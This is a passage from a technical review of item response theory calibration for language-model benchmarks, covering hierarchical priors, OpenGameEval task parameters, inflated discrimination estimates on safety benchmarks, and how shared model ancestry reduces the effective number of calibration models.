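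An analyst who ignored the responses and entered 1 for every item's discrimination would have had a typical error of about 0.26, because the logarithms of the true discriminations had a standard deviation of only 0.25. With 250 examinees, the hierarchical priors reduced that error to between 0.17 and 0.19. The vague prior gave much larger errors than entering 1 for every item.

The reported uncertainties were less reliable than the estimates. With 250 examinees, the variational method with hierarchical priors gave an average standard error of 0.07 for the discriminations, less than half the actual error of 0.17. Markov chain Monte Carlo with the same priors gave 0.35, nearly twice its actual error of 0.19. Natesan and colleagues suspect they drew too few samples in some hierarchical runs.

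König and colleagues tested samples as small as 50 examinees, with 25 or 50 items. Hierarchical priors gave smaller typical errors than fixed ones for both item parameters at every sample size, and the estimates did not become noticeably more biased until the sample fell below about 100. The researchers attribute part of this success to how they parameterised the model. If the software samples each item's difficulty and the spread σ directly, a small σ confines all the difficulties to a narrow region that is hard to sample. They removed this problem with a non-centred parameterisation, which samples a standard normal score z for each item and calculates its difficulty as μ + σz.

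*Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022), a follow-up with 864 simulated conditions, reported unbiased estimates with as few as 50 examinees, provided that the spreads had suitable priors. "Unbiased" here means that the errors average out over items. Pooling makes high discriminations too low and low ones too high, and these errors can cancel. *HBMIRT*, which introduces software for hierarchical calibration, warns that an average bias can hide this pull towards the centre. In its simulations, 95% intervals for item intercepts were 6% wider with hierarchical priors than with the correct priors, compared with 151% wider for maximum likelihood.

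These gains matter because conventional estimates from small samples can be far off. In *Estimability before accuracy*, a simulation of classroom-sized tests, no true discrimination was much above 2, but with 40 examinees the largest estimate averaged 5.77, even among the runs that produced an admissible solution.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) has already applied the method to language models, calibrating six benchmarks on 102 models with hierarchical priors on every parameter, as Natesan and colleagues had done. But the simulations used independent examinees, and in König and colleagues' 2020 study 95% of the true discriminations lay between about 0.6 and 1.6. The discriminations of benchmark tasks can vary far more, which makes the prior less informative and therefore less helpful for a small cohort.

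### OpenGameEval's 13 models

Turkel and colleagues work at the games company Roblox, and their benchmark tests language models inside the company's game editor. In one task, the model must edit a school so that all its lights start switched on. Software then checks the edited scene, a simulated play session or both. The 13 models are three Claude models from Anthropic, three Gemini models from Google, five GPT models from OpenAI and two GLM models from Z.ai. Each made 16 attempts at each of the 84 tasks, and their overall pass rates ranged from 37% to 52%.

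Turkel and colleagues fitted a 2PL to the number of passes in each set of 16 attempts, and described the fit as a diagnostic rather than a precise measurement. They put hierarchical normal priors on the difficulties and log discriminations, with centres and spreads estimated from the data. Using logarithms forces every discrimination to be positive, so the fit cannot show that weaker models do better on a task. Mislevy, who also used logarithms, warned analysts to look for faulty items separately.

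A model's particular strength on a task affects all its attempts at that task, as in Wang and colleagues' nine-model calibration. The 2PL treats the 16 attempts as independent, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

The tasks may not be exchangeable either. Turkel and colleagues divide them into 59 that require writing code and 25 that require only changes to the game scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first of the 13 models on the code tasks but eighth on the scene tasks. The calibration pools all 84 tasks towards one centre and gives each model a single ability.

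### Abilities nested in families

Turkel and colleagues did not want to treat the models as 13 independent test takers, so they built each ability from a part that the model shares with its family and a part of its own:

$$\theta_m = \sqrt{\rho}\,\phi_{f(m)} + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\,\varepsilon_m$$

Here φ is the family's part, with one value for each of the four families, and ε is the model's own part. Both have standard normal priors. The share ρ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The square roots keep the total variance at 1, because multiplying a quantity by √ρ multiplies its variance by ρ, and the variances of independent quantities add:

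$$\text{Var}(\theta_m) = \rho \times 1 + (1 - \rho) \times 1 = 1$$

ρ is the correlation that the prior assumes between the abilities of two models from the same family. If ρ is 0, the models are unrelated, and if it is 1, all the models in a family have the same ability. The fixed total sets the unit of the scale, which the responses alone can't determine in a 2PL. *Analysing Standard Progressive Matrices (SPM-LS) with Bayesian Item Response Models* notes more generally that priors can help to identify a response model.

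After fitting, Turkel and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the 13 abilities lay between families:

| Calculation | Share between families | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the family term | 79% | 71% to 87% |
| Without the family term | 76% | 67% to 84% |
| Family labels shuffled at random | 25% | 3% to 59% |

The family term did not create the clustering, since the share is almost as high without it. The shuffled result matches the 25% expected from unrelated models, because when 13 values fall at random into four groups, the group means account for 3/12 of the variance on average. The clustering also appears in the raw scores, without any response model, with about 72% of the variance in overall pass rates lying between families.

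The clustering limits the information the cohort provides about the tasks. The three Gemini models have overall pass rates between 50.6% and 51.6%, so they provide evidence about almost the same point on the ability scale. The slope of a task's curve depends mainly on four groups of models, one for each family.

The family term changes the task parameters very little because it affects them only through the abilities, which 84 tasks with 16 attempts each already determine quite well. A family-level prior would matter more if each model had attempted only a few tasks.

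### A change of prior that changed the unit

Turkel and colleagues' main analysis used a prior that expected difficulties to have a spread of about 0.3. The data pushed the estimate to 1.50, so the prior was holding it back. They therefore repeated the calibration with much wider priors on the centres and spreads of both item parameters:

| Quantity | Main priors | Diffuse priors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of difficulties (σ) | 1.50 | 8.04 |
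| Range of difficulties | −2.2 to 3.1 | −11.1 to 16.0 |
| Median discrimination | 1.96 | 0.42 |
| Largest discrimination | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Ability variance between families | 79% | 79% |

The magnitudes changed about fivefold between the two analyses, but the order of the tasks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for both difficulty and discrimination. Turkel and colleagues conclude that the orderings are trustworthy, but not the magnitudes.

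They attribute the instability to the large number of extreme results. In 54.7% of the 1,092 combinations of model and task, the model passed all 16 attempts or failed all 16, and they argue that only the prior then keeps the difficulty finite. This is true of a task on which every model has the same extreme result. On most tasks, though, a model that always fails pulls the difficulty up while another that passes pulls it down, which can keep the estimate finite without a prior.

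A change of scale explains the fivefold change more simply. Predictions depend on a(θ − b), so if the discriminations shrink fivefold and the difficulties grow fivefold, the abilities must also spread out fivefold, or every curve would become much too flat. The fixed variance of 1 doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the prior distribution of abilities, and the 13 models' actual abilities can be much closer together.

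In the main analysis, the 13 abilities evidently have a standard deviation well below 1. The task of switching a city's lights on and off by time of day has a discrimination of 12.97 and a difficulty of 0.27. If the abilities had a standard deviation of 1, the average pass rate on this task would be about 39%, but it was 14%. The published parameters and pass rates of the seven most clearly discriminating tasks all imply a standard deviation of about 0.2. The tight prior on the spread of difficulties apparently compressed the whole scale, including the abilities, and the diffuse priors removed that compression.

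The two analyses nearly coincide when measured in standard deviations of the 13 abilities. The difficulties run from about −11 to 16 in both, and the largest discrimination is between 2.6 and 2.8. An evaluator could therefore have removed most of the apparent sensitivity by rescaling the fitted abilities to a standard deviation of 1 before publishing. The rank correlations of 0.999 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because changing the unit cannot reorder the tasks. Both analyses use the same response model and assume that all tasks come from one population, so comparing them doesn't test either choice.

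### Six unsolved tasks with high discriminations

All 13 models failed six of the tasks on every attempt, although each task's human-written solution passed the automatic checks. These six tasks therefore provide no information about how the models differ, yet the analysis ranked them all between 6th and 12th of 84 by discrimination.

The response model can account for an unsolved task in two ways. The task may be so hard that even a gently rising curve stays near zero for all 13 models, or it may be only moderately hard but have a curve that rises steeply at an ability above all of theirs. For a model of ability 0, a difficulty of 7 with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2.3 with a discrimination of 3 both predict about one pass in a thousand. The hierarchical prior makes a difficulty far from those of the other tasks improbable, so the fit accounts for part of the failure by raising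 the discrimination. The responses set no upper limit on the discrimination, and very large values pull up the average that the software reports.

Under the main priors, these tasks had an estimated difficulty of about 2.3 and an estimated discrimination of about 6.3. Under the diffuse priors, the estimates were 11.8 and 1.3. These estimates are the same after allowing for the change of unit, which explains why the tasks stayed at the top of the ranking under the diffuse priors. The intervals for these tasks' discrimination were about 4.6 times as wide as those for other tasks. Turkel and colleagues rightly advise against interpreting these parameters.

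The published values don't fit the correction that Turkel and colleagues describe. To avoid infinite estimates, they counted zero passes as half a pass and 16 passes as 15.5. An unsolved task would then look like one that every model passes 3% of the time, so a nearly flat curve would fit it best and its discrimination should be ordinary or low. Under the published values, however, a model of ability 0 has about one chance in two million of passing an unsolved task, as if the software had used the original zeros. The four tasks that every model always solved are just as uninformative, but they are missing from the top twelve. Both results would follow if the software rounded the corrected counts down to whole numbers, turning 0.5 into 0 and 15.5 into 15, but this is only a guess.

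Turkel and colleagues avoided the problem in their main findings by using intervals instead of ranks. They identified seven tasks whose entire 95% interval for discrimination lay above the median task, and the same seven met this criterion under both sets of priors. None of the seven is an unsolved task. An evaluator who built a short test from the twelve tasks with the highest estimated discriminations would have included six that every model fails.

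### What the family term leaves out

Turkel and colleagues introduced the family term because treating the models as independent would understate how correlated their responses are. But the term describes only abilities. The response model has no term δ for family item effects, so once the abilities are known, it still treats the results of two Claude models on a task as independent.

Their own results show that a single ability per model is not enough. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash passed 51.7% and 51.6% of attempts, but their results differed significantly on 17 tasks. One model did better on eight of these and the other on nine. In simulations in which the two models of a pair differed only by chance, the same test flagged 0.6 tasks on average. A 2PL with positive discriminations gives the abler model the higher chance of passing every task, so it cannot produce real differences in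 both directions. The comparison does not show how many of these differences whole model families share, but any shared differences will distort the task parameters.

Discrimination estimates are particularly sensitive to differences between groups of models that ability doesn't explain. The six Claude and Gemini models have an average pass rate of 50%, and the seven GPT and GLM models 42%, so a task's estimated discrimination depends heavily on the gap between these two groups. Their abilities differ by only about 0.33 in the units of the main analysis, so a task with the median discrimination of 1.96 should separate them by about 0.65 logits. If the Claude and Gemini models did half a logit better on the task than their abilities predict, and the GPT and GLM models half a logit worse, the gap would grow to 1.65 logits. The estimated discrimination would then rise to about 5, above the lowest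 value among the seven selected tasks.

If each family were equally likely to deviate up or down, one task in 16 would have this pattern of signs, or about five of the 84. The seven tasks may still be good at separating strong models from weak ones. Turkel and colleagues found that the seven share an expectation that the prompt implies but does not state, for instance that a flashlight should give light. Companies could also differ in how well they train their models to notice these unstated expectations, which would be a family item effect.

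Including family item effects would add 336 unknowns, four for each of the 84 tasks. A hierarchical prior could constrain them by using all the tasks to estimate how large such effects usually are. With four families, however, a steep curve and a set of family effects would often explain a task's results almost equally well. The discrimination intervals would then widen, and some of the seven tasks might no longer stand out from the median.

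## 192 models on safety benchmarks: inflated discrimination

Seven OpenGameEval tasks stood out because their estimated discriminations were high. Selecting items on that basis introduces a bias, because some of the highest estimates are high only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this bias on safety benchmarks, using a cohort of models large enough to split in two.

### A large cohort with many relatives

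They collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other three cover over-refusal, health questions and truthfulness. They dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067 items, with between 200 (Health-ORSC) and 1,318 (OR-Bench-Hard) per benchmark. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark.

The 192 models come from 36 developers, but four companies supply 88 of them: Alibaba (36, all Qwen models), Mistral (19), OpenAI (17) and Google (16). Counting by developer also misses some related models, such as five from DeepSeek, Nous Research and NVIDIA that have Llama, the name of Meta's model family, in their names.

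Some entries are near-duplicates, such as GPT-4o mini and a dated snapshot of it. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some models' responses a second time, the median model's score changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer and on 25% of those in TruthfulQA, where the automatic judge is less stable. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, two runs of one model would differ on about 320 of the 5,067 items. Among the 134 models with complete scores, the most similar pair differed on 284 items, so those two models are about as alike as two runs of one model.

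Even weak correlation between the errors of models from the same developer would make the cohort much less informative. If the errors of any two such models on an item had a correlation of 0.1, and errors were uncorrelated across developers, the average error of the 192 models would vary as much as the average of 81 independent ones.

### The spread of the estimates

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set aside the 1PL's better BIC partly because of the size of BIC's penalty and partly because the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within every benchmark. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since estimation error would spread the estimates out even if all the items were equally discriminating. With 170 independent models and 800 items that all have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty at the cohort's mean, the lowest estimate would be about 0.35 and the highest about 1.65. Estimates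 for items far from the mean would spread further.

The likelihood-ratio test is better evidence because it accounts for chance variation. It rejected equal discriminations on every benchmark, with p-values below 10<sup>−109</sup>, assuming the models are independent.

Response models with more parameters than the 2PL fit little better. The 3PL improved the Akaike criterion only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some bad responses, which acts like a guessing floor. A four-parameter model, which also allows for occasional failures by the strongest models, never did better than the 2PL. On several benchmarks, the software failed to find the four-parameter model's best fit. The likelihood it found was lower than the 3PL's, which is impossible at the true maximum because the 3PL is a special case of the four-parameter model.

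### Why the highest estimates are too high

Every estimated discrimination is the true value plus an error. Suppose a benchmark has 99 items. Ninety have a true discrimination of 1 and nine have 1.5, and the error is equally likely to be −0.6, 0 or +0.6:

| True discrimination | Error | Estimate | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 | 30 |
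| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | +0.6 | 2.1 | 3 |

The errors average zero over all 99 items. An evaluator who wants the 33 most discriminating items picks the three estimated at 2.1 and the thirty estimated at 1.6. All 33 estimates are 0.6 too high, so they average 1.65 when the true discriminations average 1.05. If the evaluator recalibrated these items on new, unrelated models, the new errors would average zero and the average estimate would fall to about 1.05, 64% of its earlier value. The selection also misses six of the nine items with the highest true discrimination.

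Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated it with a 3PL model and banks of 197 and 788 items. They compared random tests with adaptive tests, which choose each item for the information it provides at the examinee's estimated ability. With the larger bank and 500 examinees for calibration, more than 90% of the items in the adaptive tests had overestimated discriminations at some ability levels, compared with about half in the random tests.

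The errors in the examinees' ability estimates hardly changed as a result, because an item with an overestimated discrimination is still usable. But the adaptive tests overstated their precision. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, they overstated information by about 30% with 500 examinees, and by nearly 40% at one ability level. An evaluator would therefore get reasonable scores with error bars that are too narrow.

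Olea and colleagues also tried choosing items by difficulty alone. This almost eliminated the bias but made the ability estimates less accurate. They describe another approach from a dissertation by Willse, which uses one calibration to choose the items and a second to score the examinees, so that the errors that got an item chosen don't affect the scores. Splitting 192 models this way would leave only 96 for each calibration.

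### What survives in the other half

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort at random into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and checked the same items' discriminations in the second. They averaged the results over ten random splits:

| Benchmark | Share retained without priors | Share retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
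| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors were a log-normal distribution for discrimination and a normal distribution for the intercept, the d in aθ + d.

If the second half's estimates are right, 28% retention means the first half overstated these discriminations by a factor of 3.6. A short test built from these items using the first half's estimates would appear to provide about 13 times as much information as it does for models near the items' difficulties. With 68% retained, it would appear to provide about twice as much as it does. The final calibration uses the whole cohort, so its estimates should be less inflated than those from either half.

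Ordinary random error cannot explain losses as large as those seen without priors. Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty at the cohort's mean, and each half had 90 independent models. The standard error would be 0.28, and the 25 highest estimates in one half would average about 1.58. In the other half, the estimates for those items would average 1, or 63% of the first figure. The same calculation for HarmBench's 296 items gives 66%.

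The extra loss probably comes from items that split the models perfectly and so have no finite estimate. Easy items are especially prone to this. If exactly one of 90 models fails an item with a true discrimination of 1, that model has about an 8% chance of being the weakest, which makes the split perfect. In the other half, the only failure might come from an average model, which would give a slope near zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that on most benchmarks the 2PL estimates without priors were still changing when the software reached its iteration limit.

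With priors, retention of 68% and 76% is only slightly more than the 63% and 66% that noise would produce if every item were equally discriminating, and priors would raise that baseline by shrinking the noise. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would achieve 100% retention and make selection pointless. The priors here were not that strong, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the priors left most of the estimates unchanged. Still, the test is much better evidence that priors remove runaway estimates than that the selected items are the best ones.

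A stricter measure would be how much of the selected items' advantage over the average item remains in the second half. If the average discrimination were 1 in both halves and the selected items had 2 in the first, 68% retention would put them at 1.36 in the second, a loss of nearly two thirds of their advantage.

Families with members in both halves also inflate retention. A random split puts about 18 Qwen models in each half. Suppose Qwen models average one standard deviation above the cohort mean in ability, and one item is a logit easier for them than their abilities predict. Qwen models make up 19% of each half, so to a first approximation this raises the item's estimated discrimination by 0.19 in both. In the split-half test, that increase would look like real discrimination.

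### Short tests against random ones

Inflated discriminations matter less if the selected items still predict how new models score on the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by calibrating and selecting items using only a random 75% of the models, then predicting the full-benchmark scores of the other 25%. They repeated this for 20 splits. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items of each size and converted the results on those sets to full-benchmark scores in the same way.

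With about ten items, adaptive tests had 18% to 34% less error than random ones on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. At 25 items, their error was 4% to 21% lower. At 50 items, random sets did as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Using ten adaptive items instead of a full benchmark cuts the number of items by 97% to 99%, but random selection would achieve most of that reduction. If error falls with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Even using 23 random items would cut the number of items by 92% on HarmBench and 98% on OR-Bench-Hard.

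Fixed tests, which give every model the same items, had smaller gains in some areas. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three broad abilities account for most of the differences between models across the eight benchmarks, and built a 25-item test for each ability. Compared with using random items, selecting items reduced the error by 24% for strictness in refusing, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for harm that depends on context.

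Adaptive selection did best on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. Its estimates of that score from 25 items had 22% less error than estimates from 25 random items, and random selection needed about 55 items to be as accurate.

Random samples catch up because they represent the whole benchmark. *HoloCosm* (2026), a study of shortened benchmarks, points out that a random sample estimates the full score without data from earlier models. The estimate's error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Selected items may overrepresent certain topics or levels of difficulty, and adding more items of the same kind does not correct that. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) cites other studies in which random sampling was competitive and short-test results depended on the models used for calibration.

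Random selection also carries a risk, because an evaluator who publishes a short benchmark uses only one random set. *HoloCosm* found that single sets varied substantially in quality even when random selection did well on average. An average over 100 random sets does not show how bad an unlucky draw would be.

Few of the held-out models in these comparisons are substantially new to the calibration, since 181 of the 192 models share a developer with at least one other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in their summary of the study that future models will need their own calibration.

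### Fewer models and more items

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers six safety benchmarks with much smaller cohorts, 77 to 82 models on four of them and 29 on the other two. The researchers held out ten models at a time, so they had only 19 for calibrating each of the last two, one of which was SafetyBench, with 11,435 items. They fitted the 2PL with py-irt, a scalable tool of the kind that Jiang and colleagues found could be unreliable with few models.

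The two studies also used different priors. Both put a log-normal prior on discrimination, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* put its second prior, a standard normal, on difficulty instead of the intercept. This can raise the estimated discriminations of easy items. Suppose a model of ability 0 passes an item 98% of the time. A discrimination of 1 with a difficulty of −3.9 gives that pass rate, and so does a discrimination of 2 with a difficulty of −1.95. The priors make the second pair more than a hundred times as probable as the first, because a standard normal has very little density at −3.9. A prior on the intercept would have the same density for both pairs, since both have an intercept of 3.9. Easy items are common on some of these benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the items.

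The researchers suggest using the spread of the estimated discriminations to predict where adaptive testing will help. They measure spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafety to 0.97 on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge. But the two highest ratios came from the two benchmarks with only 29 models, and small cohorts produce noisier estimates. If every item had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty at the mean, estimation errors alone would give a ratio of about 0.49 with 29 models and 0.30 with 77. AIR-Bench 2024 had a ratio of 0.92 with 82 models, however, so noise does not fully explain the high ratios.

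The table compares how well adaptive and random tests reproduced the full-benchmark ranking of the ten held-out models. The figures are rank correlations, averaged over 70 to 100 splits:

| Benchmark | Models | Shorter test | Adaptive / random | Longer test | Adaptive / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 6 items | 0.91 / 0.73 | 38 items | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 51 items | 0.91 / 0.78 | 260 items | 0.97 / 0.96 |
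| HarmBench | 77 | 9 items | 0.88 / 0.88 | 17 items | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 20 items | 0.91 / 0.75 | 63 items | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 78 items | 0.90 / 0.86 | 234 items | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 68 items | 0.70 / 0.70 | 3,000 items | 0.82 / 0.97 |

On HarmBench, randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones from about ten items onward, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear adaptive advantage at that length. Their cohort was more than twice as large, which would make the discrimination estimates more accurate. But they also measured errors in scores instead of rankings, so cohort size may not explain the difference.

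The paper attributes the convergence on AIR-Bench to a shortage of highly discriminating items, which adaptive tests soon use up and larger random sets are more likely to include. This is unlikely, because if 1% of the 5,694 items were exceptional, a random set of 50 would contain only 0.5 of them on average. A simpler explanation is that 38 random items already rank the models almost perfectly, which leaves little room for improvement.

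SafetyBench is the most troubling case. The correlation was only 0.82 with 3,000 adaptively chosen items, while about 556 random items were enough to pass 0.90. The problem lies in which items the method selected. The estimated parameters were good enough to score the models, since random items scored with the same parameters reached 0.97. Giving different models different items was not the cause either, since one of the fixed selections, which give every model the same items, also reached only 0.82.

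Inflated discriminations cannot fully explain this result. If the estimates were pure noise, the items with the highest estimates would do as well as randomly chosen ones. They did worse, so they must differ systematically from the rest of the benchmark. Difficulty is part of the difference, because the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.91 when the researchers drew a fixed selection evenly from four bands of difficulty. The selected items may also come disproportionately from some of SafetyBench's seven categories. With only 19 models in the calibration, they may be the items that best separate one model family from another.

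## A thousand leaderboard entries with shared ancestry

A calibration cohort can be large and still contain few lineages. The 1,000 leaderboard entries on which Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, but they come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Only 869 of the entries are distinct checkpoints (saved sets of model weights).

Paquin and Jain call this redundancy "harmless" for item parameters and correct only for its effect on statistics that count models. They are stricter about the items, putting the effective number closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, because questions in the same subject share a topic, source and format. The same reasoning applies to models that share a base.

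### What more siblings cannot fix

Suppose the 1PL holds except for family item effects, the terms δ that shift the logit of passing item i for every model in family f. The cohort has F families of m models each, so N = Fm models in total. The effects δ average 0 and have a standard deviation of τ logits, and they are independent from one family to the next. To a first approximation, the calibrated difficulty is then off by

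$$\hat{b}_i - b_i \approx -\frac{1}{F} \sum_{f=1}^{F} \delta_{i,f} + \varepsilon_i$$

where ε is the random error from having only N passes and failures. If a typical model passes the item with probability p, the variance of the total error is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{1}{N p (1 - p)}$$

Adding more models from the same families reduces only the random term of the error. With 50 families of 20 models each, an item that half the models pass, and family effects with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, the family term contributes an error of 0.10 logits and the random term 0.06. Increasing each family to 200 models would reduce the random term to 0.02 but leave the family term at 0.10. Doubling the number of families would reduce the family term to 0.07.

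Simulations with independent respondents do not include this floor. Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty of their item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N with 100 or more respondents, for both pass-or-fail responses and recorded probabilities. On a real leaderboard, the error would follow that curve only until the family term dominated.

### The effective number of models

The same result can be written in terms of a correlation. Let each model's deviation on an item be its actual response minus the chance that its ability and the item's difficulty predict. Suppose these deviations have variance σ², a correlation of r within a family, and no correlation between families. The variance of their average is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, and each of the F families has m(m − 1) ordered pairs of siblings, so

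$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + F m (m-1) r \sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \big[ 1 + (m-1) r \big]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of models:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Fm}{1 + (m-1) r}$$

As m grows, this approaches F/r and never exceeds it. For 50 families, the formula gives:

| Correlation r within a family | 20 models per family | 200 models per family | Limit (50/r) | Standard error with 20 per family |
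|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 637 | 1,435 | 1,667 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 478 | 500 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 165 | 167 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 56 | 56 | 0.27 |

The standard errors are in logits and apply to the 1PL difficulty of an item that half the models pass. For such an item, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to family effects with a standard deviation of about 0.7 logits, and a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 1.5 logits.

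For a given number of families, the effective number of models is highest when the families are equal in size. In Paquin and Jain's cohort, 319 of the 1,000 entries are Llama models. If the deviations of any two Llama models had a correlation of 0.1 and all the other entries were independent, the effective number of models would be about 90. A weak correlation across a large group can reduce the effective number as much as a strong one within a small group, because the design effect depends on the correlation multiplied by the group's size.

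### Why random halves agree

From the correlation of 0.992 between their two random halves, Paquin and Jain concluded that the difficulties were mostly free of error from the sampling of models. But relatives end up in both halves, which therefore contain nearly the same family effects. Let D be the variance of the true difficulties, φ the variance of the error due to family effects, and v the variance of the random error in one half. The expected correlation is

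$$\frac{D + \varphi}{D + \varphi + v}$$

The family error φ appears in the numerator, where it counts as if it were real difficulty. With Paquin and Jain's spread of difficulties, 2.24 logits, a correlation of 0.992 implies a random error of about 0.20 logits in each half, but it doesn't limit how large φ could be. Exact copies cause a further problem because two identical entries end up in opposite halves about half the time.

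Another comparison in Paquin and Jain's paper comes closer to a split by ancestry. To check whether MMLU questions had leaked into training data, they recalibrated the items separately on 99 early models (Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2) and 606 recent ones (Llama 3, Qwen2, Phi-3, Gemma, Mixtral and Yi-1.5). The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832. If they had differed only by random error, the correlation would have been 0.967. Correcting for that error raises the observed correlation to 0.86.

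If each cohort's difficulties had the same spread as the full calibration's, a corrected correlation of 0.86 would mean that about 14% of their variance was specific to the cohort. That would be an error of about 0.8 logits, four times the random error in one of the halves.

Shared ancestry probably doesn't fully explain the drop in correlation. Independent effects of the three early and six recent lineages would need a standard deviation of about 1.7 logits to lower the correlation this far by themselves. The cohorts also differ in ability and in what their training data could have contained. Pythia models score close to 25% on MMLU, the rate expected from guessing, and a 2PL without a guessing floor will produce odd difficulty estimates from guesses. Whatever the cause, the choice of calibration models clearly matters far more than the random halves suggest.

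### Comparing families at equal ability

Paquin and Jain also tested directly for items that favour one family. The Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard check for DIF in educational testing, compares two groups of test takers only after matching them on ability. Paquin and Jain sorted the models into ten bands of ability and used the 319 Llama models as the reference group. For one item, the procedure is:

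1. In each ability band k, count the passes A and failures B in the family under study, and the passes C and failures D among the Llama models. Let T be the total.
2. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k}$$

3. Take the logarithm, which expresses the family's advantage over Llama in logits.

If 8 of 10 Yi models in a band pass the item and 20 of 40 Llama models do, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 for Yi and 1 to 1 for Llama. The odds ratio is 4, which gives Yi an advantage of 1.4 logits. By the usual convention, category A means negligible DIF, category B starts at 0.43 logits, and category C starts at 0.64. An item falls in B or C only if the difference is also statistically significant.

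The test put 42.9% of MMLU's items in category B or C for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 of the 14,042 items were in category A for all three families, so about two thirds favoured or disadvantaged at least one of them relative to Llama. Items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to show DIF. This difference remained in a second pass based on the 4,714 category A items.

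These shares imply a rough size for the family effects. If the differences from Llama are normally distributed and every difference above 0.43 logits was significant, their standard deviation is between 0.4 and 0.6 logits. Each difference combines Llama's effect with the other family's, so a single family's effects would have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 logits. On an item that half the models pass, that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.04 between models in the same family.

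This figure may be too low because a comparison with a small family can miss real differences that don't reach significance. It may also be too high because the significance test treats near-copies as independent, so it will also flag differences that come from one model and its duplicates. The matching is also coarse at the extremes. The highest ability in the cohort is 3.14, while the top tenth of a normal distribution begins at about 1.3, so models in the top band can differ by almost two logits. If one family's models sit higher within that band than the Llama models do, they will seem to have an advantage on every highly discriminating item.

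The cohort spans nine architecture families, which are broad enough that even a low correlation within them matters. If the families were equal in size and the correlation were 0.03, the effective number of models would be about 230, and the standard error of a well-matched item's difficulty would be 0.13 logits instead of 0.06.

### Agreement before and after removing difficulty

Most studies of similarity between language models do not match on ability in this way, and their figures are much higher. Some of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared are almost indistinguishable. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions (22% of the total), and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

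Accuracy also predicts agreement, even between models from different companies. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 13 percentage points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more when they come from the same company.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. In Paquin and Jain's data, independent reviewers had checked 5,984 of the MMLU items and found faults in 374. The faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. Adding families to the cohort would not correct these difficulty estimates, because every strong family fails the same items for the same reason.

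*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how far a developer can inflate a leaderboard score by testing many variants privately and submitting the best. This depends on how alike these sibling models are. To measure that under controlled conditions, Yang and Chen fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 20 ways. The variants differed in training data (four sets with no overlap), number of adjustable parameters, length of training and random seed. All 20 answered 15,361 questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

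Across the 190 pairs of variants, the correlation between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.847 to 0.939, with a median of 0.896. Using the same training data raised it by only 0.01. The shared base model therefore accounts for nearly all of the similarity, and fine-tuning it on entirely new instruction data still produces a model whose answers correlate strongly with those of the other variants.

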